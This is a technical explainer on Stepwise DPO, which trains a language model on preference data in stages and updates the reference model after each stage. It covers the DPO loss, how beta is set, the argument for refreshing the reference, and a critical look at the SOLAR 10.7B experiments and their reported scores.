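# Stepwise DPO (sDPO): preference training in stages with an updated reference model

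## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the reference model

Stepwise DPO (sDPO) trains a language model on preference data in stages. It splits an existing dataset into parts, runs direct preference optimization (DPO) on each part in turn, and uses the model from each stage as the reference model for the next. Kim, Kim and colleagues introduced the method at the Korean company Upstage in *sDPO* (2024), and their conference version (2025) appeared in the industry track of COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

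sDPO uses the same loss function as DPO, the older and much more widely used method. It changes only the reference model, which the loss uses as a point of comparison. Whether this change helps depends on what the reference model does in the loss.

### From example answers to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that can continue text but doesn't yet answer questions well. Developers usually follow it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The sDPO paper calls the resulting SFT model S.

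It is often easier to get people to judge which of two answers is better than to get them to write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO. Each judgment gives a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In their recipe, the SFT model generates both answers and a person marks the better one. A strong language model such as GPT-4 can also judge the answers.

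DPO relates preferences to numerical rewards through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer y has a reward r(y), and the probability that a judge picks A over B is sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 75% when A's reward is higher by ln 3, about 1.1. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, a property DPO relies on.

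### Raising reward while staying close to a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach that came before DPO, first fits a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high reward. Reward alone is a bad goal because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, and because a language model that maximizes reward without restraint ends up putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, calls the second problem "preference collapse".

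The goal therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

average reward − beta × KL(target model, reference model)

The target model is the one being trained. The reference model is frozen, and the target model is penalized for diverging from it. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(target probability / reference probability) over answers that the target model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Beta sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

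This goal has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible distribution over answers is

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the goal as beta × log Z minus beta times the divergence between the target model and this distribution. Training cannot change the first term, and the second vanishes only when the two match.

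Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the reward of A exceeds that of B by beta × ln 3. Then exp(r / beta) is three times as large for A as for B, so the optimal policy gives A 75% and B 25%. If beta is halved and the rewards stay the same, the factor becomes 9 and A gets 90%. If beta is doubled instead, the factor falls to about 1.73 and A gets about 63%.

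The final probabilities also depend on the starting odds. If the reference model had given A only 10%, the same factor of 3 would have raised A's odds from 1:9 to 1:3. A would then end at 25%, still the less probable answer despite its higher reward.

### The DPO loss

Computing Z means summing over every answer a language model could write, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by taking the logarithm of the formula for the optimum and solving for the reward:

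r(y) = beta × log(new probability of y / reference probability of y) + beta × log Z

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains contains nothing but the probabilities of two language models. One can put the target model in the place of the optimum and train it directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The quantity that stands in for the reward is the implicit reward:

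implicit reward of y = beta × log(target probability of y / reference probability of y)

The loss for one pair is −log sigmoid(implicit reward of the chosen answer − implicit reward of the rejected answer), and training minimizes its average over the dataset. In the example above, once the target model gives A 75% and B 25%, the implicit rewards are 0.405 × beta for A and −0.693 × beta for B. The gap is 1.099 × beta, or beta × ln 3, which is the reward difference the example started with.

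Kim and colleagues regroup the same loss by model instead of by answer:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (gamma of target − gamma of reference))

Gamma is the log of the ratio of a model's probability for the chosen answer to its probability for the rejected one. A positive gamma means the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. The target model's gamma changes throughout training, while the reference model's gamma stays fixed for each pair. The margin is the target model's gamma minus the reference model's, and it measures how far the target model has shifted toward the chosen answer relative to the reference. The DPO loss multiplies the margin by beta, applies a sigmoid to get the probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and takes the negative log of that probability. The loss shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches one.

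Training normally starts with identical copies of a model as the target and the reference. Every margin is then zero, so the sigmoid is one half and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, regardless of the data or beta. Kruzhilov (2026) notes in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that this is the loss of a random choice between the two answers. An initial loss far from 0.693 is a sign that the target and reference are different models.

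The loss falls slowly from there when beta is small. If the target model gives the chosen answer a probability of 75% and the rejected one 25%, while the reference gives each 50%, the margin is 1.099. With a beta of 0.1, that lowers the loss only to 0.640. Lowering it to 0.1 requires a margin of about 22.5, at which the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of roughly six billion. Such a factor is plausible for whole answers, because they can run to hundreds of tokens and small changes in the probability of each token multiply.

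Pairs also lose influence as the target model learns them. Each pair's contribution to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is scaled by beta × sigmoid(−beta × margin). This factor is half of beta at the start and close to zero once the margin is large. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor could make the model degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier works that observed this. A low loss also doesn't mean that the target model ranks the pair correctly. Suppose the reference model's gamma is −10 and training raises the target model's gamma to −5. At a beta of 0.1, the loss has fallen to 0.47, but the target model still gives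 the rejected answer about 150 times the probability of the chosen one. Whether a given loss implies a correct ranking therefore depends on the reference model's gamma.

### Why the reference is normally the SFT model

The derivation does not require a particular reference model. Developers mostly use the SFT model, which is also the target model's starting point. Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO assumes the answers in the pairs come from the reference distribution, so the SFT model is a natural choice if it wrote them. When no such model is available, they fine-tune a substitute on the chosen answers. The justification is weaker when developers reuse a public dataset whose answers came from other models.

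There are also practical reasons to use an SFT model as the reference. Computing the loss requires the reference model's probability for each answer in the data, which Kim and colleagues note that proprietary models like GPT-4 do not provide. That probability should also be reasonably high, since the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where it is tiny, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. An SFT model is already available, and it gives the same probabilities as the target model when training starts.

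Using the SFT model as the reference has a drawback, because it is the model that the developers want to improve. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) argue in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that penalizing departures from it can limit what DPO achieves. Developers can weaken the penalty by lowering beta, or update the reference model, as sDPO does.

### Setting beta

A very large beta keeps the target model so close to the SFT model that it learns little, while a very small one removes the restraint that keeps its text coherent. Liu and colleagues measured which values of beta worked best for two 7-billion-parameter models, one from the Mistral family and one from Tulu 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, and used the SFT model as the reference each time. The scores come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which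 GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own. These scores correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. The third column gives the share of held-out pairs for which the Mistral model assigns the chosen answer the higher probability.

| Beta | Mistral 7B, score | Mistral 7B, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 7B, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 |
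| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate output |

The Mistral score rises from 14.03 to 16.25 as beta falls from 0.1 to 0.01, then drops to 12.36 at 0.005. The dip at 0.05 suggests noise of about a point, so the difference between 0.02 and 0.01 is probably noise too. The drop at 0.005 is much larger. For Tulu 2, the decline starts at a higher beta, and the text is unusable at the lowest.

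The ranking column shows why a smaller beta helps at first. At a beta of 0.1, the implicit reward ranks 71.8% of the held-out pairs correctly, but the model's own probabilities rank only 49.5% correctly, which is about chance. The target model has shifted in the right direction, but not far enough to overturn the SFT model's ranking. At 0.005, the ranking is the best in the table, but the answers are worse. Liu and colleagues found that a small beta produced extreme changes in the probability of a few tokens. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-answer token lost the most probability, and the models wrote longer answers.

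These results are from 2024, on small models of that time, but newer work has found the same general pattern. Dutulescu and colleagues varied beta from 0.2 to 0.002 on Olmo 3 7B, a recent open model, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. Standard DPO did best near 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002.

Such sweeps are harder to interpret because beta also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it makes the training steps smaller. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and found that the distance from the reference peaked at an intermediate beta of about 0.002 to 0.003. Below that range the model barely moved, although the theoretical optimum is furthest from the reference there. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW partly hide this effect because they rescale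 the steps. Beta therefore sets how far the optimum lies from the reference, but how much of that distance a run covers also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

The customary value of β in 2023 was 0.1. Zephyr, an open model whose training recipe many later projects copied, used it, and Kim and colleagues took their training settings from Zephyr. Judged by the 2024 sweep, this value keeps the target model closer to the SFT model than is best. A newer reference model also lets the target model move further from the SFT model, which may explain part of sDPO's advantage over plain DPO.

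Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand, is still in use. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the October 2026 report on the Swiss open models Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe applying it to the 70-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, on 245,898 pairs. They followed it with online DPO, which samples and judges new answers during training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used online DPO without the offline stage. Their offline beta was 25, far above 0.1, but their version of the loss divides beta by the length of the answer, which gives 0.05 for an answer of 500 tokens.

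## How stepwise DPO works and the argument for it

A developer who finds the SFT model too restrictive as a reference could borrow a better one, such as an open model already trained on preferences. Kim and colleagues point out that a suitable model may not exist, and that borrowing one means giving up control over the reference, which raises safety concerns. sDPO instead produces its own newer reference models from the same preference data that a single DPO run would use.

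### The algorithm

1. Divide the preference data into T parts, D1 to DT.
2. Take the SFT model S as the starting model M0.
3. At stage t, make two copies of the previous stage's model, M(t−1). Freeze one copy as the reference model and train the other, the target model, on part Dt with the DPO loss.
4. Call the trained copy Mt and repeat step 3 with the next part of the data.
5. Keep MT, the model from the last stage, as the final model.

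The paper's experiments use two stages. S is a fine-tuned version of Upstage's SOLAR 10.7B. D1 is OpenOrca, with about 12,000 pairs, and D2 is Ultrafeedback Cleaned, with about 60,000. The first stage is therefore ordinary DPO on a sixth of the data, and only the second stage differs. Each pair is used in only one stage, so the final model has trained on as much data as a model from a single DPO run on both datasets.

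Two later methods have similar names. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) compares single reasoning steps instead of whole answers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses SDPO to mean Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes after seeing feedback on its answer. The SDPO stage that Xu and colleagues describe for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model uses this self-distillation method.

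### Why the target does not restart from S

Step 3 replaces both the reference and the target. Kim and colleagues also considered replacing only the reference and restarting the target from S at every stage. They worried that continuing from the previous model might make later stages harder to stabilize, since that model has already trained under a falling learning rate, but they continued from it anyway. With a restart, the final model would train directly only on the last part of the data, and the earlier parts would affect it only through the reference.

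Their other reason for starting the second stage from M1 was its lower initial loss. On Ultrafeedback Cleaned, the mean log-ratio (gamma) was −38.60 for S and −25.10 for M1. A pair with these values has a margin of −13.50 if S is the target and M1 the reference. With an illustrative beta of 0.1, its loss is −log sigmoid(−1.35), or about 1.58, compared with 0.69 when both are M1. The average loss over all pairs is at least this high, because the loss is a convex function of the margin. This fits the paper's loss curves, where the second stage starts at a much higher loss from S than from M1.

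Kim and colleagues say the higher loss could make training unstable, but they don't show a failed run. In the example, the factor that scales the pair's gradient is 0.79 instead of 0.5, so the first updates are about 60% larger, which seems manageable.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) use this kind of restart in *Pre-DPO*. They train the SFT model with DPO, make the result the reference, and then train the original SFT model again on the same data. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, this scored 39.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.3 for one epoch of plain DPO and 35.2 for two epochs, which take about as much compute as the restart. Restarting can work when the developer tunes beta and the learning rate for it, as Pan and colleagues did. They didn't compare it with continuing from the trained model, so it's still unclear which start is better.

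### The reference as a "lower bound"

The main argument for sDPO uses a form of the DPO loss that subtracts the reference model's gamma from the target model's. Minimizing this loss pushes the target's gamma above the reference's on average, so Kim and colleagues call the reference's gamma a lower bound. M1 has a higher gamma than S, so it should set a stricter bound, and they expect the stricter bound to produce a better-aligned model.

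M1 had trained only on OpenOrca, yet its mean gamma on Ultrafeedback Cleaned was 13.50 higher than S's, so some of what it learned carried over to pairs it had not seen. Its mean gamma was still negative, which could reflect answer length rather than a preference for bad answers. Every extra token lowers the probability of an answer, so gamma tends to be negative when the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one. Pan and colleagues found that the two answers in an UltraFeedback pair differ in length by an average of 46.5% of the longer answer's length.

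The DPO loss penalizes a gamma below the reference's but doesn't rule it out, so "lower bound" is too strong a term. The loss is averaged over the training pairs, so the target can fall below the reference on some of them. The loss doesn't directly limit gamma on other pairs.

The next stage starts at a loss of 0.693 whether the target and reference are both copies of S or both copies of M1, because the two are identical at that point. Using M1 raises gamma by 13.50 for both, so the higher bound also doesn't make the stage harder at its start. Kim and colleagues describe the rising bound as a curriculum that moves from easy to hard optimization tasks. Raising gamma further may be harder for M1 than for S, but the reference's higher gamma doesn't establish that.

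A higher gamma does not always make a better reference model. By the lower-bound argument, M2, the model after the second stage, would be the best reference of the three, since its mean gamma on Ultrafeedback Cleaned was 84.35, far above the other two. But if M1 were trained on the same data with M2 as the reference, a typical pair would start at a loss of about 10.9. M2's gamma was so high because it had just trained on those pairs, and Kim and colleagues attribute the value to overfitting. They warn that an open model could have the same problem if its training data overlap with the developer's preference data.

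Overlap isn't always harmful, though. Using Qwen2.5 3B, Pan and colleagues randomly split UltraFeedback in half and trained a reference model on each half. When they then trained the SFT model on the first half, it scored 13.9 with the reference trained on that half, 12.9 with the other reference, and 11.6 with the SFT model as the reference. On the second half, the three scores were 14.1, 13.8 and 13.9, which are too close to tell apart. A reference can therefore be useful on its own training data, and a high gamma alone doesn't show whether it will be.

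### Does a more aligned reference give a better model?

Kim and colleagues tested this premise before testing sDPO itself. They trained two fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and varied only the reference model. The H4 scores below are averages over four benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA), which are scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to given answers.

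| Reference model | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 65.84 | 66.10 |
| The SFT model itself | 68.87 | 68.41 |
| SOLAR-0-70B | 67.86 | 68.90 |
| Intel-7B-DPO | 70.13 | 69.72 |

Intel-7B-DPO, a small model already trained with DPO, beat the SFT model as a reference by about 1.3 points in both cases. SOLAR-0-70B, ten times larger, lowered one score by a point and raised the other by half a point. Kim and colleagues conclude that prior alignment matters more than size. But the two references also come from different families, since Intel's model builds on Mistral 7B, as both targets do, while SOLAR-0-70B builds on Llama 2.

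Liu and colleagues found that the family matters a great deal. They trained their Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B models against two stronger references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which themselves score 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. These are the scores of the trained models:

| Beta | Mistral 7B, Mistral v0.2 as reference | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 as reference | Tulu 2 7B, Mistral v0.2 as reference | Tulu 2 7B, Llama 3 as reference |
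|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74 | 13.29 | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | 20.25 | 9.59 | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 19.58 | 10.99 | degenerate output | 10.31 |
| 0.01 | 17.18 | 15.37 | degenerate output | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate output | 3.29 |

Mistral 7B's best score was 16.25 with its own SFT model as the reference, 20.25 with the newer Mistral model, and 15.37 with the much stronger Llama 3. For Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, using Llama 3 as the reference raised the best score from 10.46 to 11.17, but with the Mistral reference Tulu 2 stayed below the 8.50 it scored before DPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the target, probably through a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. They have no measure that predicts compatibility in advance.

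M1 should pass this test easily, since it was trained from S. In their closest experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the SFT model again with their best DPO-trained Mistral 7B as the reference. The best result was 16.75 at a beta of 1, compared with 16.24 for the reference. At the other four values of beta, the new model scored between 14.80 and 15.20, below its reference. A gain of half a point at one of five settings is weak evidence. Pan and colleagues report larger gains from the same procedure, an average of 2.5 points across four models when they include references trained with SimPO, a method that uses no reference model.

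In all of these experiments, unlike in sDPO, the reference and the target are different models when training starts, so the target can learn something from the reference. With a large beta, most of the gradient comes from pairs on which the target's gamma is below the reference's, so training pulls the target toward the reference's ranking. This imitation may account for much of Mistral 7B's high scores at a beta of 1 or 10. Pan and colleagues describe the reference as a way of weighting the data, because it gives more weight to pairs that it ranks strongly in the right direction.

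Neither effect is present at the start of an sDPO stage, because the target and reference are identical. The target has nothing to learn from the reference, and every pair has the same weight of one half. The evidence that a better separate reference helps therefore supports sDPO only indirectly. Any benefit from using M1 as the reference must come from measuring the target's further changes from M1 instead of from S.

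### What refreshing the reference does at the optimum

The closed-form optimum of DPO makes it possible to work out what that change of starting point does. Suppose that each stage reaches its exact optimum, and let r1 and r2 be the rewards that the two parts of the data express. Leaving out the constants that make the probabilities add up to one, the models after the two stages are

M1(y) ∝ S(y) × exp(r1(y) / beta)

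M2(y) ∝ M1(y) × exp(r2(y) / beta) = S(y) × exp((r1(y) + r2(y)) / beta)

The rewards from each stage add up in the exponent. If all T stages have the same reward r, the exponent is T × r / beta, or r / (beta/T). The result is the same model that a single DPO run would reach with S as the reference and beta/T in place of beta.

In the earlier example, one run multiplied the odds of A by 3, which raised its probability from 50% to 75%. A second stage multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, so M2 gives A a probability of 90%. One run with half the beta would give the same result. A third stage would raise A's probability to about 96%.

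This follows from DPO's closed form, though Kim and colleagues don't give the derivation. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity for repeated rounds of training with an automatically checked reward in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice between a fixed and an updated reference as a way to set the strength of regularization. With an updated reference, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but the model can still end up far from the original after repeated rounds.

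For sDPO with two stages and a beta of 0.1, the equivalent single run has a beta of 0.05, so a developer could get the same optimum without splitting the data. The order of the data does not affect the optimum, because r1 + r2 equals r2 + r1. Starting the target model from S or from M1 also makes no difference, because the optimum depends only on the reference, the reward and beta. If order or initialization matters in practice, it must be because training stops short of the optimum.

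Real training can end far from the formula's solution. The formula covers every possible answer to a prompt, while the data contain two answers and usually a single verdict. With one verdict per pair, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum, and the outcome depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. For example, M2's gamma is 109 higher than M1's on the same pairs. At a beta of 0.1, this corresponds to a 99.998% probability that the judge prefers the chosen answer, and few judges are that consistent. The two datasets may also reward different things, and the second stage can undo part of the first. Shu and colleagues show that errors from incomplete training in each round accumulate, moving the model away from the exact path.

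Refreshing the reference also changes the size of the updates. Consider M1 at the start of the second stage and a pair with the average gammas above. The factor that scales the pair's gradient depends on the reference and beta as follows:

| Reference | Beta | Margin | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (refreshed) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.050 |
| S (fixed) | 0.1 | 13.50 | 0.021 |
| S (fixed) | 0.05 | 13.50 | 0.017 |

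With S as the reference, the loss counts this pair as partly learned and gives it less than half its full weight. Updating the reference resets the margin to zero and restores the full weight. In a short run, updating the reference can therefore move the model further than halving beta would, although the two have the same optimum. Adaptive optimizers reduce the difference.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument that such resets make training more efficient, but they study reinforcement learning in which the model learns from answers it samples itself. They prove that with a fixed reference, a basic algorithm called REINFORCE can make the best answers extremely rare even while the average reward rises. The model then hardly ever samples them, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. Repeatedly resetting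 the reference to the latest model avoids this, because the penalty can stay strong in each round while the improvements accumulate. The proof doesn't carry over to sDPO, which doesn't face this particular problem because its chosen answers are in the dataset however improbable they become.

### Ordering the data from easy to hard

sDPO needs a rule for dividing the data. In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues simply used one existing dataset per stage and left better ways of splitting to future work. The later version adds an easy-to-hard rule. It computes a "reward accuracy" for each dataset under the initial model, which is the share of pairs whose chosen answer receives the higher reward. Datasets with a high accuracy count as easy and come first.

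Kim and colleagues don't say how they compute this reward. DPO's implicit reward, the obvious candidate, can't put the datasets in order, because it compares the target with the reference, and before training both are S. The reward is then beta × log 1, or zero, for every answer, so every pair is a tie. Liu and colleagues accordingly list an accuracy of 50% for both of their models before DPO.

The rule would also work if one counted the pairs for which S gives the chosen answer the higher probability, measured S against the pretrained model it came from, or used a separate reward model. These readings could produce different orders, so anyone who wants to reproduce the rule has to pick one. Counting pairs is sensitive to length, so a dataset with long chosen answers would look hard even if its pairs were easy to judge.

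The easy-to-hard rule is also separate from the curriculum in the lower-bound argument. That curriculum comes from the reference's rising gamma and would exist even if the data were divided randomly. The rule determines which pairs the model sees first, and a developer could apply it with S as the reference throughout. It sorts whole datasets instead of individual pairs, so in the two-stage experiments it decides only whether OpenOrca or Ultrafeedback Cleaned comes first.

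## What the SOLAR 10.7B experiments show

Kim and colleagues tested sDPO on one base model, SOLAR 10.7B, which Upstage released in December 2023. In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) describe building it from Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They made two copies, cut the last 8 layers from one and the first 8 from the other, and stacked the remaining layers into a 48-layer model. The stacked model at first performed worse than Mistral 7B, but further pretraining quickly fixed that.

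Upstage then fine-tuned the model on example answers and trained it on preference data to produce SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct. The April 2024 version of the SOLAR paper names sDPO as the method used for the preference training. The model card, Upstage's *SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0*, calls it "iterative DPO training, a proprietary alignment strategy". The released model averages the weights of two preference-trained models, one better at mathematics and one better at most other tasks, so its scores don't measure sDPO alone. The evidence for the method comes from the separate experiment in the sDPO paper.

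### sDPO against plain DPO

In that experiment, plain DPO trained on the OpenOrca and Ultrafeedback Cleaned pairs together, while sDPO trained on one dataset after the other. Kim and colleagues report these scores:

| Benchmark | SFT model | DPO | sDPO | sDPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 67.32 | 69.62 | 71.33 | +1.71 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 85.96 | 87.16 | 88.08 | +0.92 |
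| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 65.95 | 66.00 | 65.39 | −0.61 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.80 | 67.90 | 72.45 | +4.55 |
| H4 (average of the four) | 69.51 | 72.67 | 74.31 | +1.64 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 60.48 | 61.02 | 68.83 | +7.81 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.14 | 7.35 | 7.43 | +0.08 |

TruthfulQA accounts for 1.14 of the 1.64 points that sDPO gains on H4. The average of the other three benchmarks rises only from 74.26 to 74.93. TruthfulQA is a small test, with 817 questions according to *Optimizing Alignment with Less* (2024). With that many questions, the sampling error of a score around 70 is roughly 1.6 points, so the 4.55-point gain on TruthfulQA is probably not just luck in the choice of questions. But training also varies from run to run, and Kim and colleagues report no repeat runs.

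The MT-Bench gap is too small to mean much. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B five times with each of several DPO variants. The MT-Bench scores of identical setups typically had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. If SOLAR's scores vary as much, two runs of the same method would often differ by 0.08.

sDPO's largest gain is on EQ-Bench, where plain DPO hardly improved on the SFT model. The benchmark requires answers in a fixed template that a program can read. A model could therefore score higher by following the template more reliably, without judging emotions any better, and the total score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement.

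The sDPO paper also compares its model with larger ones, including Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, which has about 47 billion parameters. The sDPO model had the higher H4 score, 74.31 against 73.40. This lead also depended on TruthfulQA, since Mixtral had the higher average on the other three benchmarks, 76.34 against 74.93. These models are now long out of date, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

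### The order of the data or the newer reference?

sDPO differs from plain DPO in two ways at once. It refreshes the reference model between stages, and it keeps the two datasets apart. To test the second change, Kim and colleagues also ran sDPO on a mixed split. They drew one sixth of the pairs from the combined data for the first stage and used the rest for the second, so the stages had the same sizes as before. Together with the two main runs, this fills three cells of a two-by-two table of H4 scores:

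| | Reference stays the SFT model | Reference refreshed after stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets mixed | 72.67 (plain DPO) | 72.56 (sDPO, mixed split) |
| OpenOrca first, then Ultrafeedback Cleaned | not run | 74.31 (sDPO) |

Updating the reference model did not improve the score when the data was mixed. The mixed-split model scored 0.11 points below plain DPO, and its TruthfulQA score was 67.81 against 67.90. The gain appeared only when the datasets were kept separate. This weakens the argument that a newer reference is enough to produce a better model, since the mixed split also had one. But Kim and colleagues don't report the mean gamma of that reference, so it may have been less demanding than M1.

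The missing result, for ordered data with a fixed reference, would show how much updating the reference contributes. If this setup also scored about 74.3, the order would account for the whole gain and developers could skip updating the reference. A score near 72.6 would mean that the gain requires both changes together. The three existing scores don't favor either outcome.

The upper row doesn't fully isolate the effect of updating the reference model either. Each sDPO stage has its own learning-rate schedule, so the rate rises and falls twice, compared with once in plain DPO. A benefit from the updated reference model could in principle have offset harm from the second schedule. A fair test for the empty cell would keep both stages and both schedules and change only the reference model.

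Even if the order matters, the reason may be which dataset came last rather than which was easier. The ordered run finished on Ultrafeedback Cleaned alone, whereas about 10,000 of the 60,000 pairs in the mixed split's second stage came from OpenOrca. Ultrafeedback Cleaned is the better dataset for TruthfulQA. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied ordinary DPO to a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with 14 different preference datasets. A version of UltraFeedback raised the model's truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3, while about 12,900 Orca pairs raised it only to 57.9. Finishing on the dataset that improves TruthfulQA more could therefore produce a gain concentrated in TruthfulQA, whichever dataset was easier. Running the two datasets in reverse order would help to distinguish these explanations, but Kim and colleagues compared their order only with the mixed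 split.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more runs. They divided the data into stages, either at random or by difficulty. A pair counted as easy if a judge such as GPT-4 gave its two answers very different scores. They replaced the reference model with the current model whenever the two differed by more than a set amount. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human rankings. The table gives averages over five runs. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and GPT-4-Turbo judges the answers.

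| Training | Llama 3, MT-Bench | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5, MT-Bench | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 8.15 | 35.2 | 7.68 | 30.5 |
| "Pooled" DPO | 7.98 | 33.1 | 7.55 | 28.8 |
| Random stages, refreshed reference | 8.08 | 34.5 | 7.60 | 29.5 |
| Easy-to-hard stages, refreshed reference | 8.28 | 38.5 | 7.82 | 33.2 |

Random stages with a refreshed reference did slightly worse than standard DPO in all four columns, and easy-to-hard stages did better. This matches the pattern on SOLAR. The right baseline is uncertain, because Li and colleagues say pooled DPO trains on all pairs in random order and uses more data than standard DPO. If the staged runs also used that larger set, pooled DPO is the fairer comparison, and random stages did slightly better than that single run. With either baseline, the order of the stages made a larger difference than splitting training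 into stages.

This is better evidence for an easy-to-hard order than the SOLAR experiment because Li and colleagues sorted individual pairs within one dataset instead of choosing which of two datasets came first. But every ordered run in their study also updated the reference model, so neither study tested that order with a fixed reference model.

### How the explanation changed between versions

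The first version of the sDPO paper, from March 2024, calls the mixed-split model "sDPO Strat.", for stratified sampling, which draws the same share from each dataset. Kim and colleagues concluded from its results only that how the data is split can affect performance, and that the "natural split" into existing datasets worked best. The October 2024 version reports the same scores under the name "sDPO Rand.", for random partitioning, and presents the comparison as evidence for its new easy-to-hard rule.

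Both versions use the two datasets in the same order and report the same scores for these runs, so the rule looks like an explanation added after the result. It may still be right, but these runs don't independently confirm it. The later version did add a different kind of evidence, scores on EQ-Bench and MT-Bench. The first version had left out text-generation tasks to keep the experiments simple.

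Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mostly with SOLAR 10.7B and had limited computing resources. They expect the results to carry over to similar models because SOLAR uses the common Llama 2 architecture, but they call for experiments on other models. They also suggest adding tests in which people or strong AI systems judge the answers.

### The same scores with a different description of the data

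The SOLAR paper compares several preference-trained models, and one of them, "DPO v3", has the same scores as the sDPO model on all four H4 benchmarks, to two decimal places. DPO v3 started from an SFT model called "SFT v3+v4", whose four scores also match those of the SFT model in the sDPO paper. Separately trained models are very unlikely to match this closely, so the two papers are probably reporting on the same models.

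The sDPO and SOLAR papers describe the model's training data differently. The sDPO paper lists OpenOrca and Ultrafeedback Cleaned, while the SOLAR paper lists Ultrafeedback Clean and a synthetic mathematics dataset for DPO v3, but not OpenOrca. Upstage built the mathematics pairs by rephrasing questions and answers, then marking the rephrased answer as chosen and the original as rejected. The H4 values below for the SOLAR paper's models are averages of the four relevant scores in that paper.

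| Model | Preference data, as described | H4 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT v3 | none | 68.67 | 57.93 | 64.14 |
| DPO v1, from SFT v3 | Ultrafeedback Clean | 74.52 | 72.04 | 58.83 |
| DPO v2, from SFT v3 | Ultrafeedback Clean, synthetic maths | 74.37 | 71.71 | 60.27 |
| SFT v3+v4 | none | 69.51 | 58.80 | 66.57 |
| DPO v3, from SFT v3+v4 | Ultrafeedback Clean, synthetic maths | 74.31 | 72.45 | 62.32 |
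| sDPO, from S | OpenOrca, then Ultrafeedback Cleaned | 74.31 | 72.45 | not reported |

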